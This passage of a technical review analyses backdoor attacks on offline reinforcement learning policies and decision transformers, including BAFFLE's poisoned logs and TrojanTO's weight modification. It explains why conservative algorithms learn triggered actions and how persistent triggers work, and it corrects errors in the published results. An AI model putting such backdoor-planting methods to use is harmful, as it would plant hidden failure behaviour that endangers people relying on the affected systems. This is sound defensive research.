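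5. **Repeat the training with several random seeds.** Running 100 test episodes averages out the robot's starting position and the timing of the trigger, but all 100 test the same trained network. Gong and colleagues mention no repeated training. Dai and colleagues average three runs, which is enough to expose a backdoor that works only when the policy is ruined but too few to say how often a given attack succeeds.

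## Why CQL, IQL and TD3+BC learn the triggered behaviour

A conservative algorithm's preference for logged actions does not protect it against BAFFLE, because the attacker writes the bad action into the log beside the trigger. A sensible log would rarely show a robot throwing itself to the ground. In the poisoned log's triggered states, however, the data contains the bad action but not the sensible one, so the algorithm prefers the bad action.

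### A poisoned record in each algorithm

TD3+BC has the simplest objective. Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, took TD3, an online algorithm that trains a value network and a policy network together, and added a copying term to the policy's objective:

maximise λ · Q(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − a)²

Here a is the logged action. The factor λ is 2.5 divided by the average size of Q in the current batch, so the value term stays near 2.5 whatever the scale of the rewards. In a poisoned record, s contains the trigger and a is the weak policy's action. The copying term is highest, at zero, when the policy outputs that action. The value term doesn't push the policy away from it, because the value network has learned from the same record, which pairs the bad action with a high reward and with the state that followed normal hopping.

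IQL, or implicit Q-learning, never estimates the value of an action outside the log. Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, train three networks. Q(s, a) estimates the value of a logged action, V(s) estimates the value of the state, and the policy π copies logged actions with weights:

- V: minimise w · (Q(s, a) − V(s))², where w is 0.7 if Q(s, a) is above V(s) and 0.3 if it is below
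- Q: minimise (r + γ · V(s′) − Q(s, a))²
- π: maximise exp(3 · (Q(s, a) − V(s))) · log π(a|s)

The unequal weights 0.7 and 0.3 pull V towards the better logged actions, so V approximates a maximum over actions in the data. The difference Q(s, a) − V(s) is the advantage, which measures how much better an action is than the others logged in that state. The exponential turns the advantage into a copying weight, capped at 100. Kostrikov and colleagues used these settings for the walking robots.

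If a state has only one logged action, IQL fits V(s) to that action's Q(s, a) alone, and the two converge. The advantage is then 0 and the weight is exp(0) = 1, whatever the reward. A reward of −100 would lower Q and V equally and leave the weight at 1, so IQL copies the bad action even if the attacker does not raise its reward.

BCQ, or batch-constrained Q-learning, restricts the choice of actions directly. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, train a generative model that proposes actions resembling those logged in similar states. A second network adjusts each proposal within a small range, and the policy takes the adjusted proposal with the highest value:

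π(s) = the action with the highest Q(s, aᵢ + ξᵢ), for proposals a₁, …, aₙ from the generative model

where ξᵢ is the small adjustment. In a triggered state the model has learned to propose the weak policy's torques. The value network can choose only among slightly different versions of them, and the adjustment is too small to turn a fall back into a hop.

CQL, or conservative Q-learning, has no copying term. It changes the value estimates instead. The version that Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, used for their main experiments trains Q to minimise

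α · (log Σ exp Q(s, a′) − Q(s, a)) + ½ · (Q(s, a) − target)²

averaged over the log, where the sum runs over every possible action a′, a is the logged action and the target is the usual r + γ · Q at the next state. The logarithm of the summed exponentials is a smooth version of the maximum. Minimising it pushes down whichever actions currently have high values, while the term −Q(s, a) pushes the logged action back up. Torques vary continuously, so an implementation estimates the sum from samples. The official code draws ten actions from each of its sampling distributions, according to *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023).

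CQL's penalty raises the value of logged actions and lowers the value of others. The logged action is hopping in ordinary states but falling in triggered states, so in triggered states the penalty raises the value of falling and lowers the value of hopping.

### One triggered state, two actions

The reward matters little here, as a small example shows. Suppose there is one triggered state, in which the robot can either hop, with torques (0.42, −0.15, 0.80), or fall, with torques (−1.00, 1.00, −0.95), as in the example record in the earlier section. The log contains only the fall. Suppose also that the value network's estimate for hopping in this state is 349.4, carried over from ordinary states.

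In BAFFLE's version of the logged fall, with a reward of 3.6 and a false next state, the fall has a value of 350.1. If the attacker keeps the false next state but sets the reward to 0, the value is 346.5. In an accurate record, where the robot falls, it is 118. The table gives the action that each algorithm prefers.

| Algorithm | Fall worth 350.1 | Fall worth 346.5 | Fall worth 118 |
|---|---|---|---|
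| Q-learning with no conservative term | fall | hop | hop |
| Behaviour cloning | fall | fall | fall |
| IQL | fall (weight 1) | fall (weight 1) | fall (weight 1) |
| TD3+BC | fall (2.50 against −3.90) | fall (2.48 against −3.90) | fall (0.84 against −3.90) |
| BCQ | fall (the only proposal) | fall (the only proposal) | fall (the only proposal) |
| CQL | fall at once | fall after 4 updates | fall after about 460 updates |

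The TD3+BC figures are the values of its objective, taking the average magnitude of Q as 350. Hopping scores 2.5 × 349.4 / 350 for value and loses 6.40 for its squared distance from the logged torques. The honest fall scores 1.66 less than hopping for value, which is much smaller than hopping's 6.40 penalty.

The CQL figures assume α = 5 and a step size of 0.1. In the middle column, hopping's value starts 2.9 above the fall's. Each update raises the fall's value, and lowers hopping's because hopping is the unlogged action with the highest value. After four updates, the fall leads by 0.04. In the last column, hopping starts 231 ahead and loses about 0.5 per update. Nothing in the log raises its value again, so it eventually drops below the fall's, which the network correctly estimates at little more than 118.

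Only the algorithm with no conservative term ever hops. The conservative algorithms are designed to avoid actions that the data does not contain, and the data contains no hop in this state. BAFFLE's high reward is unnecessary for them as long as each state has its own entry in a table. The reward matters for an algorithm that relies on its value estimates without a conservative term, and, as explained below, it can matter for the conservative algorithms too when a neural network replaces the table.

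### Guarantees that assume an honest log

The theorems for BCQ and CQL show the limits of their protection. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that Q-learning on a fixed log converges to the optimal values for a decision problem whose transitions occur with the frequencies in the log. If the log is a fair sample of the real environment, this problem resembles the real one. BAFFLE's log corresponds to a different problem, in which the weak policy's torques are an excellent choice in a triggered state because the robot earns a reward of 3.6 and keeps running.

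Kumar and colleagues show that CQL likewise maximises return in the problem implied by the log, minus a penalty for departing from the logged behaviour. The penalty at a state s is

D(s) = Σ π(a|s) · (π(a|s) / π_β(a|s) − 1)

where π_β(a|s) is the share of the log's records at s that contain action a. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) identifies this as the Pearson χ² divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, which is zero when they are equal. Suppose 99% of the records at a triggered state contain the fall and 1% contain the hop. A policy that always falls pays a penalty of 1/0.99 − 1, or 0.01. A policy that always hops pays 1/0.01 − 1 = 99.

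Under CQL's safe-improvement theorem, the learned policy is, with high probability, at most a small margin worse than the policy that produced the data. The theorem assumes that the data came from the real environment, which is false for the poisoned records. Even if that assumption held, the guarantee would give little protection, because the actions at triggered states came from a policy trained to fail.

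### What neural networks change

A tabular learner can change its action at a triggered state without affecting any other state, but a neural network uses the same weights for every state. Hopper's poisoned log contains 200,000 triggered records with bad actions and 1.8 million ordinary records with mostly sensible ones, and a triggered state differs from an ordinary one in only three of its eleven readings. Training on the ordinary records therefore also pushes the network toward sensible actions at triggered states, against the bad actions recorded there.

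For any posture, nine records in ten contain a sensible action and one contains a bad action. If a behaviour cloning network ignores the three trigger readings, the average of these actions minimises its squared error. With the torques above, its first output is therefore 0.9 × 0.42 + 0.1 × (−1.00) = 0.28, with or without the trigger. A network that separates the two kinds of record perfectly outputs 0.42 without the trigger and −1.00 with it. Real networks fall between these two cases, depending on how distinctive the trigger is, how many poisoned records there are and how long training lasts.

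The raised reward matters again when the network separates triggered states from ordinary ones poorly. If it treats them as the same state, that state has two logged actions, and IQL gives them different weights. With a gap of 0.7 between their values, as in the first column of the table, the weight on the bad action is exp(3 × 0.7) = 8.2 times the weight on the good one. One bad record in ten then accounts for 48% of the total weight, and the first torque moves from 0.28 to −0.26. The size of this effect depends on the scale of the rewards, which Kostrikov and colleagues adjust before training. The effect also has a drawback for the attacker, since a network that ignores the trigger will output −0.26 during ordinary hopping too. The network therefore still has to detect the trigger if the policy is to behave normally without it.

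CQL lowers the value of actions that are not logged at a given state. At ordinary states these include the weak policy's torques, and at triggered states they include the sensible torques. If the network barely distinguishes the two kinds of state, each penalty also affects the other kind, and the two partly cancel. The ordinary states have more influence because they have nine times as many records. CQL can therefore weaken a backdoor, but it does this best when the trigger is hard to tell from normal data.

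### Does CQL suppress unusual triggers?

Zhao and colleagues motivate their own attack with nearly the opposite claim. They argue that CQL's penalty easily picks out triggers with values outside the range of the data and suppresses them, so an attacker needs a trigger made of plausible readings.

CQL computes its penalty only at states in the log and applies it to the actions that might be taken there. Kumar and colleagues explain that training uses the values of actions that are absent from the data, but never the values of absent states. No term in the objective measures how unusual a state is, so once the attacker has put a triggered state into the log, CQL treats it like any other data, even if a velocity reading is ten times higher than a real Hopper could reach.

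An extreme trigger should help the attacker. TD3+BC, for example, rescales each reading to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A median reading usually ends up close to 0, among many ordinary readings, while an extreme one ends up several units away. The network can therefore separate extreme triggers from ordinary states more easily, and the sensible actions from ordinary states interfere less with the triggered behaviour.

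The limited evidence supports the same conclusion. When Zhao and colleagues replaced BAFFLE's median trigger with a rarer reading, at the 95th percentile, CQL's return on Walker2d fell further in four of six schedules. The median trigger also damaged normal behaviour on Hopper, which they attribute to the reading being so common that the network confuses ordinary states with triggered ones. That explanation fits the mechanism above and is hard to reconcile with the claim about CQL. Both triggers are within the range of the data, though, so neither result is a direct test of an impossible reading. A proper test would train CQL on several copies of one poisoned log that differ only in how extreme the trigger is.

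CQL's penalty does act against a bad action that looks unlike anything logged in similar states, which is why Zhao and colleagues search for harmful actions close to the original ones. An unusual trigger is also easier for someone inspecting the log to find, but CQL does no such check.

### BAFFLE's results by algorithm

Gong and colleagues trained their 36 agents (nine algorithms on four tasks, with 10% of the transitions poisoned) using d3rlpy, a public library, with its standard settings. They wrongly describe BCQ as encouraging exploratory actions, which it is designed to prevent, and IQL as using implicit quantile networks, which belong to a different method. These errors should not affect the returns, because the library supplied the code.

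The table gives the clean return and the return with a 20-step trigger for behaviour cloning and the four algorithms discussed above. The last column is the average of the four published drops.

| Algorithm | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Walker2d | CARLA | Average drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 3,544 → 699 | 4,174 → 2,296 | 835 → 303 | 400 → 207 | 59.9% |
| TD3+BC | 3,564 → 732 | 4,555 → 1,924 | 2,946 → 796 | 49 → −18 | 61.9% |
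| BCQ | 3,331 → 1,552 | 4,635 → 2,025 | 2,883 → 1,185 | 221 → 23 | 56.5% |
| IQL | 3,570 → 858 | 4,451 → 1,586 | 1,629 → 724 | 420 → 379 | 53.0% |
| CQL | 3,075 → 1,951 | 4,700 → 1,710 | 3,507 → 1,656 | 419 → 216 | 49.5% |

Behaviour cloning never uses the rewards, yet its average drop is in the same range as those of the other algorithms. So on these tasks the altered actions are enough to plant the backdoor, as the two-action example predicts. Gong and colleagues describe behaviour cloning as more vulnerable than the other algorithms, but with the 20-step trigger four of the other eight had larger average drops. Their description fits the results for isolated triggers better. With a trigger at every 20th step, the published drops average 41.9% for behaviour cloning and between 22% and 23% for CQL, IQL and TD3+BC.

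That difference could mean that the value-based algorithms copy the bad action less completely, which the competition between states would explain, or that they copy it just as well and recover better afterwards. Gong and colleagues report only returns, which cannot distinguish between these explanations. Someone who holds the poisoned log can measure the copying directly by running the trained policy on the poisoned states and comparing its outputs with the logged bad actions and with its own outputs for the same states without the trigger.

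IQL's average drop is low because of CARLA. On the three robots alone, the published drops average 67.7% for IQL and 68.0% for behaviour cloning, as expected if IQL gives the poisoned records a weight near 1 and simply copies them. On CARLA, IQL's return fell only from 420 to 379, the only case in the table where an agent that had learned the task lost so little. Gong and colleagues report this as a 9.1% drop, though the returns give 9.8%.

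Behaviour cloning learned a clear backdoor from the same CARLA log, with a fall from 400 to 207, so the poisoned records were learnable. Gong and colleagues suggest that the CARLA backdoors are weaker because the patch covers so little of the image. This may partly explain the IQL result, since a network that barely responds to the patch treats poisoned and ordinary images as the same state, and IQL then compares their actions. If IQL rated the poisoned actions one unit below the state's value, their weight would fall to exp(−3), about 0.05, and they would have almost no effect on training. This is a guess, and the result could also be chance, since it comes from a single training run.

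The experiment provides little evidence about learners without a conservative term. Offline soft actor-critic, the only such learner tested, had the smallest average drop, 44.0%, but it performed poorly on all four tasks even without the trigger, so it had little performance to lose. The two-action table suggests that such a learner might resist poisoned data with low rewards, but an algorithm that fails on the clean data would not be a useful defence.

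### A re-run with smaller drops

When Wang and colleagues re-ran BAFFLE, the average drop in return was 16.0%, but the drops differed greatly between algorithms. They trained TD3+BC, BCQ and IQL with 10% of the episodes poisoned. The table compares the drops they measured for a 10-step trigger with those from Gong and colleagues, both calculated as a share of the clean return.

| Case | Gong and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
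|---|---|---|
| Hopper, TD3+BC | 70.3% | 26.2% |
| Hopper, BCQ | 33.8% | 20.9% |
| Hopper, IQL | 80.2% | 0.0% |
| Walker2d, TD3+BC | 28.9% | 11.7% |
| Walker2d, BCQ | 27.9% | 22.2% |
| Walker2d, IQL | 25.4% | 15.0% |
| Mean | 44.4% | 16.0% |

Gong and colleagues report 86.3% for IQL on Hopper using their own formula, so the choice of formula explains only a few points of the gap. Both teams used d3rlpy and the same two datasets, so a different version of the algorithm is unlikely to be the cause, although the library's version may have changed.

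The timing of the trigger probably explains much of the difference on Hopper. The original bursts seem to have come mostly early in the episode, whereas Wang and colleagues start theirs at any point, which limits the average drop to about 50% even if the robot always falls. None of their 10-step or 20-step results exceeds 50%, but this limit cannot explain a drop of zero.

The poisoned records also differed, as Gong and colleagues poisoned selected transitions while Wang and colleagues altered whole episodes. On Hopper, their six-reading trigger overwrites every velocity the policy receives with high values instead of medians. By the argument above, a network should detect such a trigger more easily. It is not entirely clear which trigger the re-run used, because the appendix describes the six readings, but another passage gives the same 15.0% for IQL on Walker2d as the result of a three-reading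 median trigger.

The bad actions may also have been less harmful. Wang and colleagues give the weak policy the triggered state, while BAFFLE gives it the true state. Because their trigger overwrites every velocity, the weak policy chooses torques for a motion that is not happening, and these may do less damage. Wang and colleagues also trained the weak policy on only 10% of the data, with the same algorithm as the victim, whereas Gong and colleagues kept the worst policy from a larger set. This could matter most for IQL, because even when trained on negated rewards it can only copy logged actions, and the worst actions in a log that is half expert data may not be very bad.

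Another result in the same paper counts against that explanation for the 0.0%. As part of their own attack, Wang and colleagues trained IQL on a Hopper log containing only 5% poisoned episodes of the same design, and the drop was 39.3%. In five of the six cases, logs with 2.5% to 5% of these episodes produced larger drops than the re-run with 10%. A smaller share of poisoned episodes should not do more damage if everything else is equal. Either the 10% poison had already damaged normal behaviour, which would make the relative drop misleading, or the results vary a lot between training runs. The appendix gives only percentages for the re-run, not the clean returns needed to tell which.

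Large variation would not be surprising. Fujimoto and Gu found that the performance of policies trained offline, including with their own algorithm, varied far more than that of policies trained online, both between test episodes and between checkpoints near the end of training. They concluded that a policy's measured performance can depend on exactly when training stops. Neither Gong and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues report repeated training runs for these figures, so the 80.2% and 0.0% drops for the same algorithm and task are single results, and nobody has measured how much such results vary.

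## Backdoors in decision transformers

Unlike CQL, IQL and TD3+BC, a decision transformer does not estimate values. It uses rewards only as part of its input, so an attacker gains little by changing them. The main published attack on these models, TrojanTO, plants its backdoor by modifying an already trained policy.

### How a decision transformer works

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, adapted the type of network behind language models, which predicts the next item in a sequence from the earlier ones. Their sequence is a trajectory, written as

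R̂₁, s₁, a₁, R̂₂, s₂, a₂, …

where s and a are the state and action at each step, and R̂ is the return-to-go, the sum of rewards from that step to the end of the episode. The log contains whole episodes, so the training program can calculate every return-to-go by adding up the later rewards.

The network receives only the last K steps, known as the context window. For the walking robots Chen and colleagues set K to 20, which is 60 items, or 0.16 seconds of Hopper's motion. At the position of each state sₜ, the network predicts the action aₜ from the return-to-go and state of that step and everything earlier in the window. Training minimises

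loss = (1/K) Σ (predicted aₜ − aₜ)²

over segments of the logged trajectories. The loss contains no reward. Chen and colleagues also tried predicting states and returns-to-go, but this did not improve performance.

When the policy is run, future rewards are not yet known, so the user supplies a target return instead. Chen and colleagues chose 3,600 for Hopper, about an expert's score. After each step, the program subtracts the reward just received. Once the agent has earned 600 points, the return-to-go is 3,000, and the network outputs the action it has learned to predict for this situation in an episode with 3,000 points still to come.

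When Chen and colleagues varied the target return for models trained on the medium-replay logs, the models' actual returns on HalfCheetah and Walker2d matched the target almost perfectly over a wide range.

### What one raised reward changes

In the earlier example of a poisoned Hopper record, BAFFLE raised a reward from 2.9 to 3.6. The table shows how this changes the return-to-go if that record is the third of four consecutive steps and the robot earns another 2,000 points afterwards. The numbers are illustrative.

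| Step | Logged reward | Return-to-go | Return-to-go after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 | 2,011.8 | 2,012.5 |
| 2 | 3.1 | 2,009.0 | 2,009.7 |
| 3 | 2.9, raised to 3.6 | 2,005.9 | 2,006.6 |
| 4 | 3.0 | 2,003.0 | 2,003.0 |

Raising the reward at step 3 by 0.7 adds 0.7 to the return-to-go at that step and every earlier step, and leaves the later ones unchanged. When the network predicts the action at step 3, every return-to-go it has received is 0.7 too high, but the differences between them are still 2.8 and 3.1, so nothing in this input marks step 3 as unusually well rewarded. The raised reward shows up only in the difference between the returns-to-go at steps 3 and 4, and the network receives the step 4 value only after it has predicted the bad action.

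*Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally that, in theory, only the latest return-to-go affects the predicted action. Successive returns-to-go differ only by rewards the agent has already received, and past rewards add no information to a history of observations and actions. In the example, the latest return-to-go rises by 0.035%. Even if an attacker raised 100 rewards in a 1,000-step episode by 0.7 each, the first return-to-go would rise by only 70 points, about 2% of a typical expert's return.

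In a decision transformer, the training loss matters more to a backdoor than the size of the reward change. The logged action in a poisoned record is the attacker's, so the network reduces its error by outputting that action when the trigger is present. The loss does not weight records by reward, whereas in IQL a higher reward can make a record count for more.

A very large change to the rewards might still have an effect. Users ask for high returns, so actions from poor trajectories should have less influence on the policy in use. An attacker who poisoned a Hopper trajectory worth 1,500 points would have to add 2,100 to make it look like an expert's. Chen and colleagues warned in 2021 that malicious reward design could cause unintended behaviour in a model that acts on a desired return. Nobody seems to have tested this with a trigger. *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer* (2024) restructures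 the network so that it cannot ignore the return-to-go. That model might be a good place to start, since it could be more sensitive to false rewards.

### Experiments with altered rewards

Chen and colleagues moved all the rewards in each trajectory to its last step. On three Hopper datasets, the decision transformer's score changed from 107.6 to 107.3, from 67.6 to 60.7 and from 82.7 to 78.5. On the same data, CQL's score fell from 111.0 to 9.0, from 58.0 to 5.2 and from 48.6 to 2.0. Each trajectory kept its true total, however, so the experiment did not test rewards that misstate the return.

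*Tackling Data Corruption in Offline Reinforcement Learning via Sequence Modeling* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tests corruption without a trigger. It corrupts the states, the actions or the rewards in 30% of the transitions in small datasets for nine tasks. With random noise, the decision transformer's average score was 50.9 after reward corruption, 46.0 after state corruption and 38.5 after action corruption. With adversarial corruption, the scores were 54.7, 48.4 and 22.1. The policy was least sensitive to corruption of the rewards and most sensitive to corruption of the actions, which it is trained to predict.

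The only test with a trigger comes from Dai and colleagues, who planted backdoors in Hopper and Walker2d models and gave the poisoned steps different rewards. The attack success rate and normal performance followed the same course whatever the reward. This evidence is limited because the target action, full positive torque on every joint, was the easiest in their experiments. When an attack succeeds nearly every time, a small effect of the reward would not be visible. They also modified trained models instead of training on a poisoned log. The best reason to expect rewards to matter little is still the form of the loss, and all of these experiments are consistent with it.

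### How TrojanTO modifies a trained policy

Dai and colleagues presented TrojanTO at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026. The attacker can change a trained model's weights but does not need the original training data. This might be someone who downloads a public model, alters it and uploads it again, or an employee with access to the weights. The victim then uses the model without training it further.

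TrojanTO is an action-level attack. Its goal is to minimise

Σ ‖π̃(s + δ) − a†‖ + λ ‖π̃(s) − π(s)‖

where π is the original model, π̃ the modified one, δ the trigger, a† the target action, and λ a weight between 0 and 1. Both models also receive the past actions and the returns-to-go, which the formula leaves out here. The first term is small when the trigger produces the target action. The second is small when the model otherwise behaves as before.

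The attacker needs ten trajectories, which could come from a few ordinary test runs of the model. Dai and colleagues took theirs from the D4RL datasets and kept only those above a minimum length, assuming that longer episodes are more successful. With so little data, a model trained on failed episodes soon starts to imitate them.

The next component, batch poisoning, uses two copies of each training batch. On the clean copy, the model learns to predict the logged actions as usual. In the other copy, the trigger appears at one randomly chosen step, and the loss covers only the action at that step, with a† as the target. A single trigger imitates the attack better than a trigger on every step of the window, because in use the trigger arrives after a run of normal states.

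Finally, Dai and colleagues train the trigger as well as the model. They fix which three readings the trigger overwrites. For the first half of training, they alternate between adjusting the trigger's values to bring the output closer to a†, with the model held fixed, and adjusting the model's weights, with the trigger held fixed. For the second half, they adjust only the weights.

### Results on six tasks

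Dai and colleagues attacked three architectures: the original decision transformer; the Graph Decision Transformer (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2023), which represents the input sequence as a graph of causal links; and the Decision ConvFormer (2023), which replaces the transformer's attention mechanism with filters that combine nearby steps.

Besides the three walking robots, the tasks were AntMaze, in which a four-legged robot crosses a U-shaped maze; Kitchen, in which a robot arm does jobs such as opening a microwave; and Pen, in which a simulated hand turns a pen to a given position. The table gives TrojanTO's attack success rates, each averaged over three random seeds and three target actions: full positive torque, an evenly rising pattern (0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on), and a fixed set of random values.

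| Task | Decision transformer | Graph Decision Transformer | Decision ConvFormer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.362 | 0.508 | 0.931 |
| HalfCheetah | 1.000 | 0.967 | 1.000 |
| Walker2d | 0.990 | 0.418 | 0.995 |
| AntMaze | 0.296 | 0.334 | 0.572 |
| Kitchen | 0.969 | 0.889 | 0.960 |
| Pen | 0.661 | 0.667 | 0.428 |
| Mean | 0.713 | 0.631 | 0.814 |

TrojanTO had an overall success rate of 0.719, and the modified models kept an average of 0.914 of their original return. Dai and colleagues compared it with BAFFLE and with IMC, an older attack that also trains the trigger and the model together. IMC had a success rate of 0.575 and kept 0.853 of the return, while BAFFLE's figures were 0.369 and 0.792.

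Many of the averages combine attacks that almost always succeed with attacks that rarely do. On Hopper, the decision transformer produced the full-torque target every time, the rising pattern 2.0% of the time and the random values 6.7% of the time, an average of 36.2%. Across the 54 combinations of task, architecture and target, TrojanTO succeeded at least 90% of the time in 33 and less than 15% of the time in 12, so its average success rate of 71.9% is a poor guide to how well any one attack works.

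The target action explains much of this. TrojanTO's combined score was 0.942 for full torque, 0.624 for the random values and 0.536 for the rising pattern. On AntMaze, the decision transformer's success rates for the same three targets were 0.640, 0.000 and 0.247.

The Pen results may be low for a simpler reason. For the rising pattern, all three attacks had a success rate of 0 on all three architectures. Pen's actions have 24 components, so if the pattern continues in steps of 0.1, the last component is 2.3 and thirteen components are above 1. If Pen's actions are limited to between −1 and 1, like Hopper's torques, no policy could produce that target. Leaving out TrojanTO's three results for this pattern on Pen raises its overall success rate from 0.719 to about 0.76.

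In Kitchen, by contrast, the attack on the decision transformer succeeded 96.9% of the time, but the modified model kept only 45.5% of its original return without the trigger, so anyone who knew the original model's score would notice the drop.

### What the 0.3% measures

Dai and colleagues contrast TrojanTO's poison rate of 0.3% of trajectories with BAFFLE's 10%, but the two percentages measure different things. BAFFLE's 10% is the poisoned share of the dataset that the victim trains on. TrojanTO's 0.3% is the amount of data the attacker collects, ten trajectories, as a share of a dataset that the attacker doesn't alter. Those trajectories never enter a dataset that the victim uses. The attacker trains on them directly and chooses the loss, the number of updates and the trigger.

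TrojanTO's 0.3% poisoning rate is a rough average across its six datasets. Ten trajectories are 0.3% of the mean dataset size of 3,318, but 1.7% of Kitchen's 600 trajectories and 0.1% of AntMaze's 10,153. The figure therefore doesn't show that poisoning 0.3% of a particular dataset's trajectories is enough to plant a backdoor.

On Hopper, more data helped the models preserve normal behaviour but hardly improved the attack. When Dai and colleagues increased the number of trajectories from 10 to 1,000, the attack's average success rate over two architectures stayed between 0.61 and 0.68, while the share of the original return that the models kept rose from 0.87 to 1.00.

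They also varied the poison rate for BAFFLE-style poisoning with full torque as the target:

| Trajectories poisoned | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.623 | 0.093 | 0.000 |
| 50% | 0.960 | 0.227 | 0.030 |
| 90% | 1.000 | 0.177 | 1.000 |

The 1.000 for Walker2d has little value, because at that poison rate the policy kept only 0.064 of its normal return.

### Problems with the BAFFLE comparison

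The 10% row of this poison-rate table conflicts with the full results in the same paper, which give the same six numbers with the two measures swapped. In the full results, BAFFLE's success rates against the decision transformer are 0.986 on Hopper, 0.930 on HalfCheetah and 0.983 on Walker2d, and the benign performance is 0.623, 0.093 and 0.000. The order in the poison-rate table is more believable, because the success rate generally rises and benign performance falls as the poison rate increases. If the two measures in that table were swapped, a Walker2d policy trained on 90% poisoned trajectories would keep its full return and hardly ever produce the target.

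The swap explains why BAFFLE's combined score on Walker2d was 0.000 although both averages were moderate. The backdoor probably never worked, and the policy kept most of its normal performance. Correcting the three swapped pairs lowers BAFFLE's overall success rate from 0.369 to about 0.33. The combined scores don't change, because swapping two numbers doesn't change their harmonic mean.

A second error is harder to correct. For the full-torque target on Decision ConvFormer, BAFFLE and IMC have identical results to three decimal places on Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d. Two different attacks would not produce the same nine numbers, so at least one set is probably a copying mistake.

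Dai and colleagues also used BAFFLE for a different purpose, to produce a chosen action, whereas Gong and colleagues designed it to lower the return. Dai's version adds the trigger to the states of 10% of the trajectories and replaces every action in those trajectories with the target. This works poorly for a decision transformer, which takes past actions as inputs. In a poisoned trajectory, the previous actions all equal the target, so the network can predict the next action by repeating the last one, and training does little to make it learn the trigger. When the trigger later appears after normal actions, repeating the last action produces another normal one.

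Gong and colleagues poisoned scattered transitions instead. If an attacker poisons 10% of transitions at random, about 13.5% of the poisoned ones come right after 19 clean ones, which is the situation in the test. Scattered poison might therefore work better on decision transformers, but Dai and colleagues do not report testing it.

TrojanTO's claim that earlier attacks are largely ineffective on these models is too strong. When the target was full torque, BAFFLE's average success rate was 0.862 as printed, or about 0.74 after correcting the swap. On the Graph Decision Transformer, it reached 0.920 on AntMaze and 0.996 on Pen, with almost no loss of normal performance. Its average fell to 0.112 when the target was the rising pattern. An attacker who needs a precise action therefore has good reason to prefer TrojanTO, but BAFFLE with a full-torque target may be enough for one who only wants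 the robot to fall.

### Which parts of TrojanTO matter

Dai and colleagues removed each component in turn and averaged the results over all tasks, architectures and targets:

| Version | Success rate | Benign performance | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.719 | 0.914 | 0.701 |
| Without trajectory filtering | 0.678 | 0.850 | 0.657 |
| Without batch poisoning | 0.528 | 0.836 | 0.517 |
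| Without alternating training | 0.507 | 0.911 | 0.517 |

Filtering has a small average effect because it helps on some tasks and hurts on others. On Hopper, removing the filter cut the attack's success rate against the decision transformer from 0.362 to 0.019. On AntMaze, removing it raised the rate from 0.296 to 0.657, and the combined score improved on all three architectures. The filter keeps long episodes. In Hopper, a long episode means the robot stayed upright, but in a maze it may mean the robot failed to find the exit. If so, the attack's weakness on AntMaze is partly due to an unsuitable filter rather than to resistance in the models.

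In alternating training, the combined score varied with the number of switches between the trigger and the weights. On the walking robots, it was 0.76 with 2 switches, 0.80 with 10, 0.66 with 100 and 0.51 with 10,000, compared with 0.59 without alternation.

The learned trigger is somewhat less well concealed than BAFFLE's. On HalfCheetah, BAFFLE's trigger set three velocity readings to 4.561, −0.060 and −0.114, while the learned trigger set them to −5.650, 6.800 and −8.510. With the rising pattern as the target, the learned trigger succeeded 55.7% of the time and BAFFLE's never did. Values of plus or minus 100 also failed completely, so a more extreme trigger is not always easier to learn, at least when the model has to learn a precise action from ten trajectories. On Walker2d, a hand-chosen trigger did better than the learned one, with 0.617 against 0.367.

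Dai and colleagues found no reliable way to choose which readings to overwrite. They measured how much each reading influenced the model's output, but both the most and the least influential ones made worse triggers than randomly chosen ones. For the main experiments, they used the three readings that had worked best in a trial on HalfCheetah and Walker2d. Two of the three architectures later had their best results on those two tasks, so the high success rates there may partly reflect this selection.

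The trigger need not be exact. Random changes of up to 10% in its values lowered the success rate from 0.895 to 0.870 on Hopper and from 0.980 to 0.777 on Walker2d, and left it at 1.000 on HalfCheetah.

### How long one trigger can last

A trigger can influence a decision transformer for several steps after it disappears, because the triggered state stays in the context window. With a window of 20 steps, a state from step 100 remains in the network's input through step 119. Dai and colleagues used this to train a persistent version of TrojanTO, which outputs the target action at the triggered step and for a fixed number of steps after it.

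With full torque as the target and persistence for 15 further steps, the combined score was 0.880 on Hopper, 0.948 on HalfCheetah and 0.973 on Walker2d, compared with 0.922, 0.972 and 0.993 without persistence. After 20 steps the trigger is no longer in the input, and Dai and colleagues report that the backdoor then switches off. The recurrent network that Yang and colleagues attacked in 2019 did not have this limit.

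Persistence lets the attacker falsify fewer observations. BAFFLE's 20-step burst requires false readings at 20 consecutive steps, but a persistent backdoor can apply full torque for 16 steps (about 0.13 seconds on Hopper) after a single false observation.

Repeated triggers also made the ordinary version of TrojanTO effective at lowering the return. After 10 consecutive triggers, the policy earned 1.8% of its normal return, compared with 55.8% for BAFFLE. After five, TrojanTO's policy still earned 76.6%, so the robot could apparently recover from five bad actions but not from ten.

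### Attacks that poison only the dataset

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published an attack designed to plant a backdoor in a decision transformer through its training log alone. The closest work is the BAFFLE tests by Dai and colleagues. More recent attacks on offline logs, such as CS-GBA by Zhao and colleagues, target conservative algorithms.

Researchers have poisoned the datasets of related policies that predict actions without using rewards. *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies* (2025) covers "clean-label" attacks, in which the attacker adds a visual patch to some observations but leaves the logged actions unchanged. The policy learns to associate the patch with an action that was already correct. The results suggest that the share of poisoned actions matters more than patch size. The experiments used discrete actions, which are easier to control than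 three or more continuous torques.

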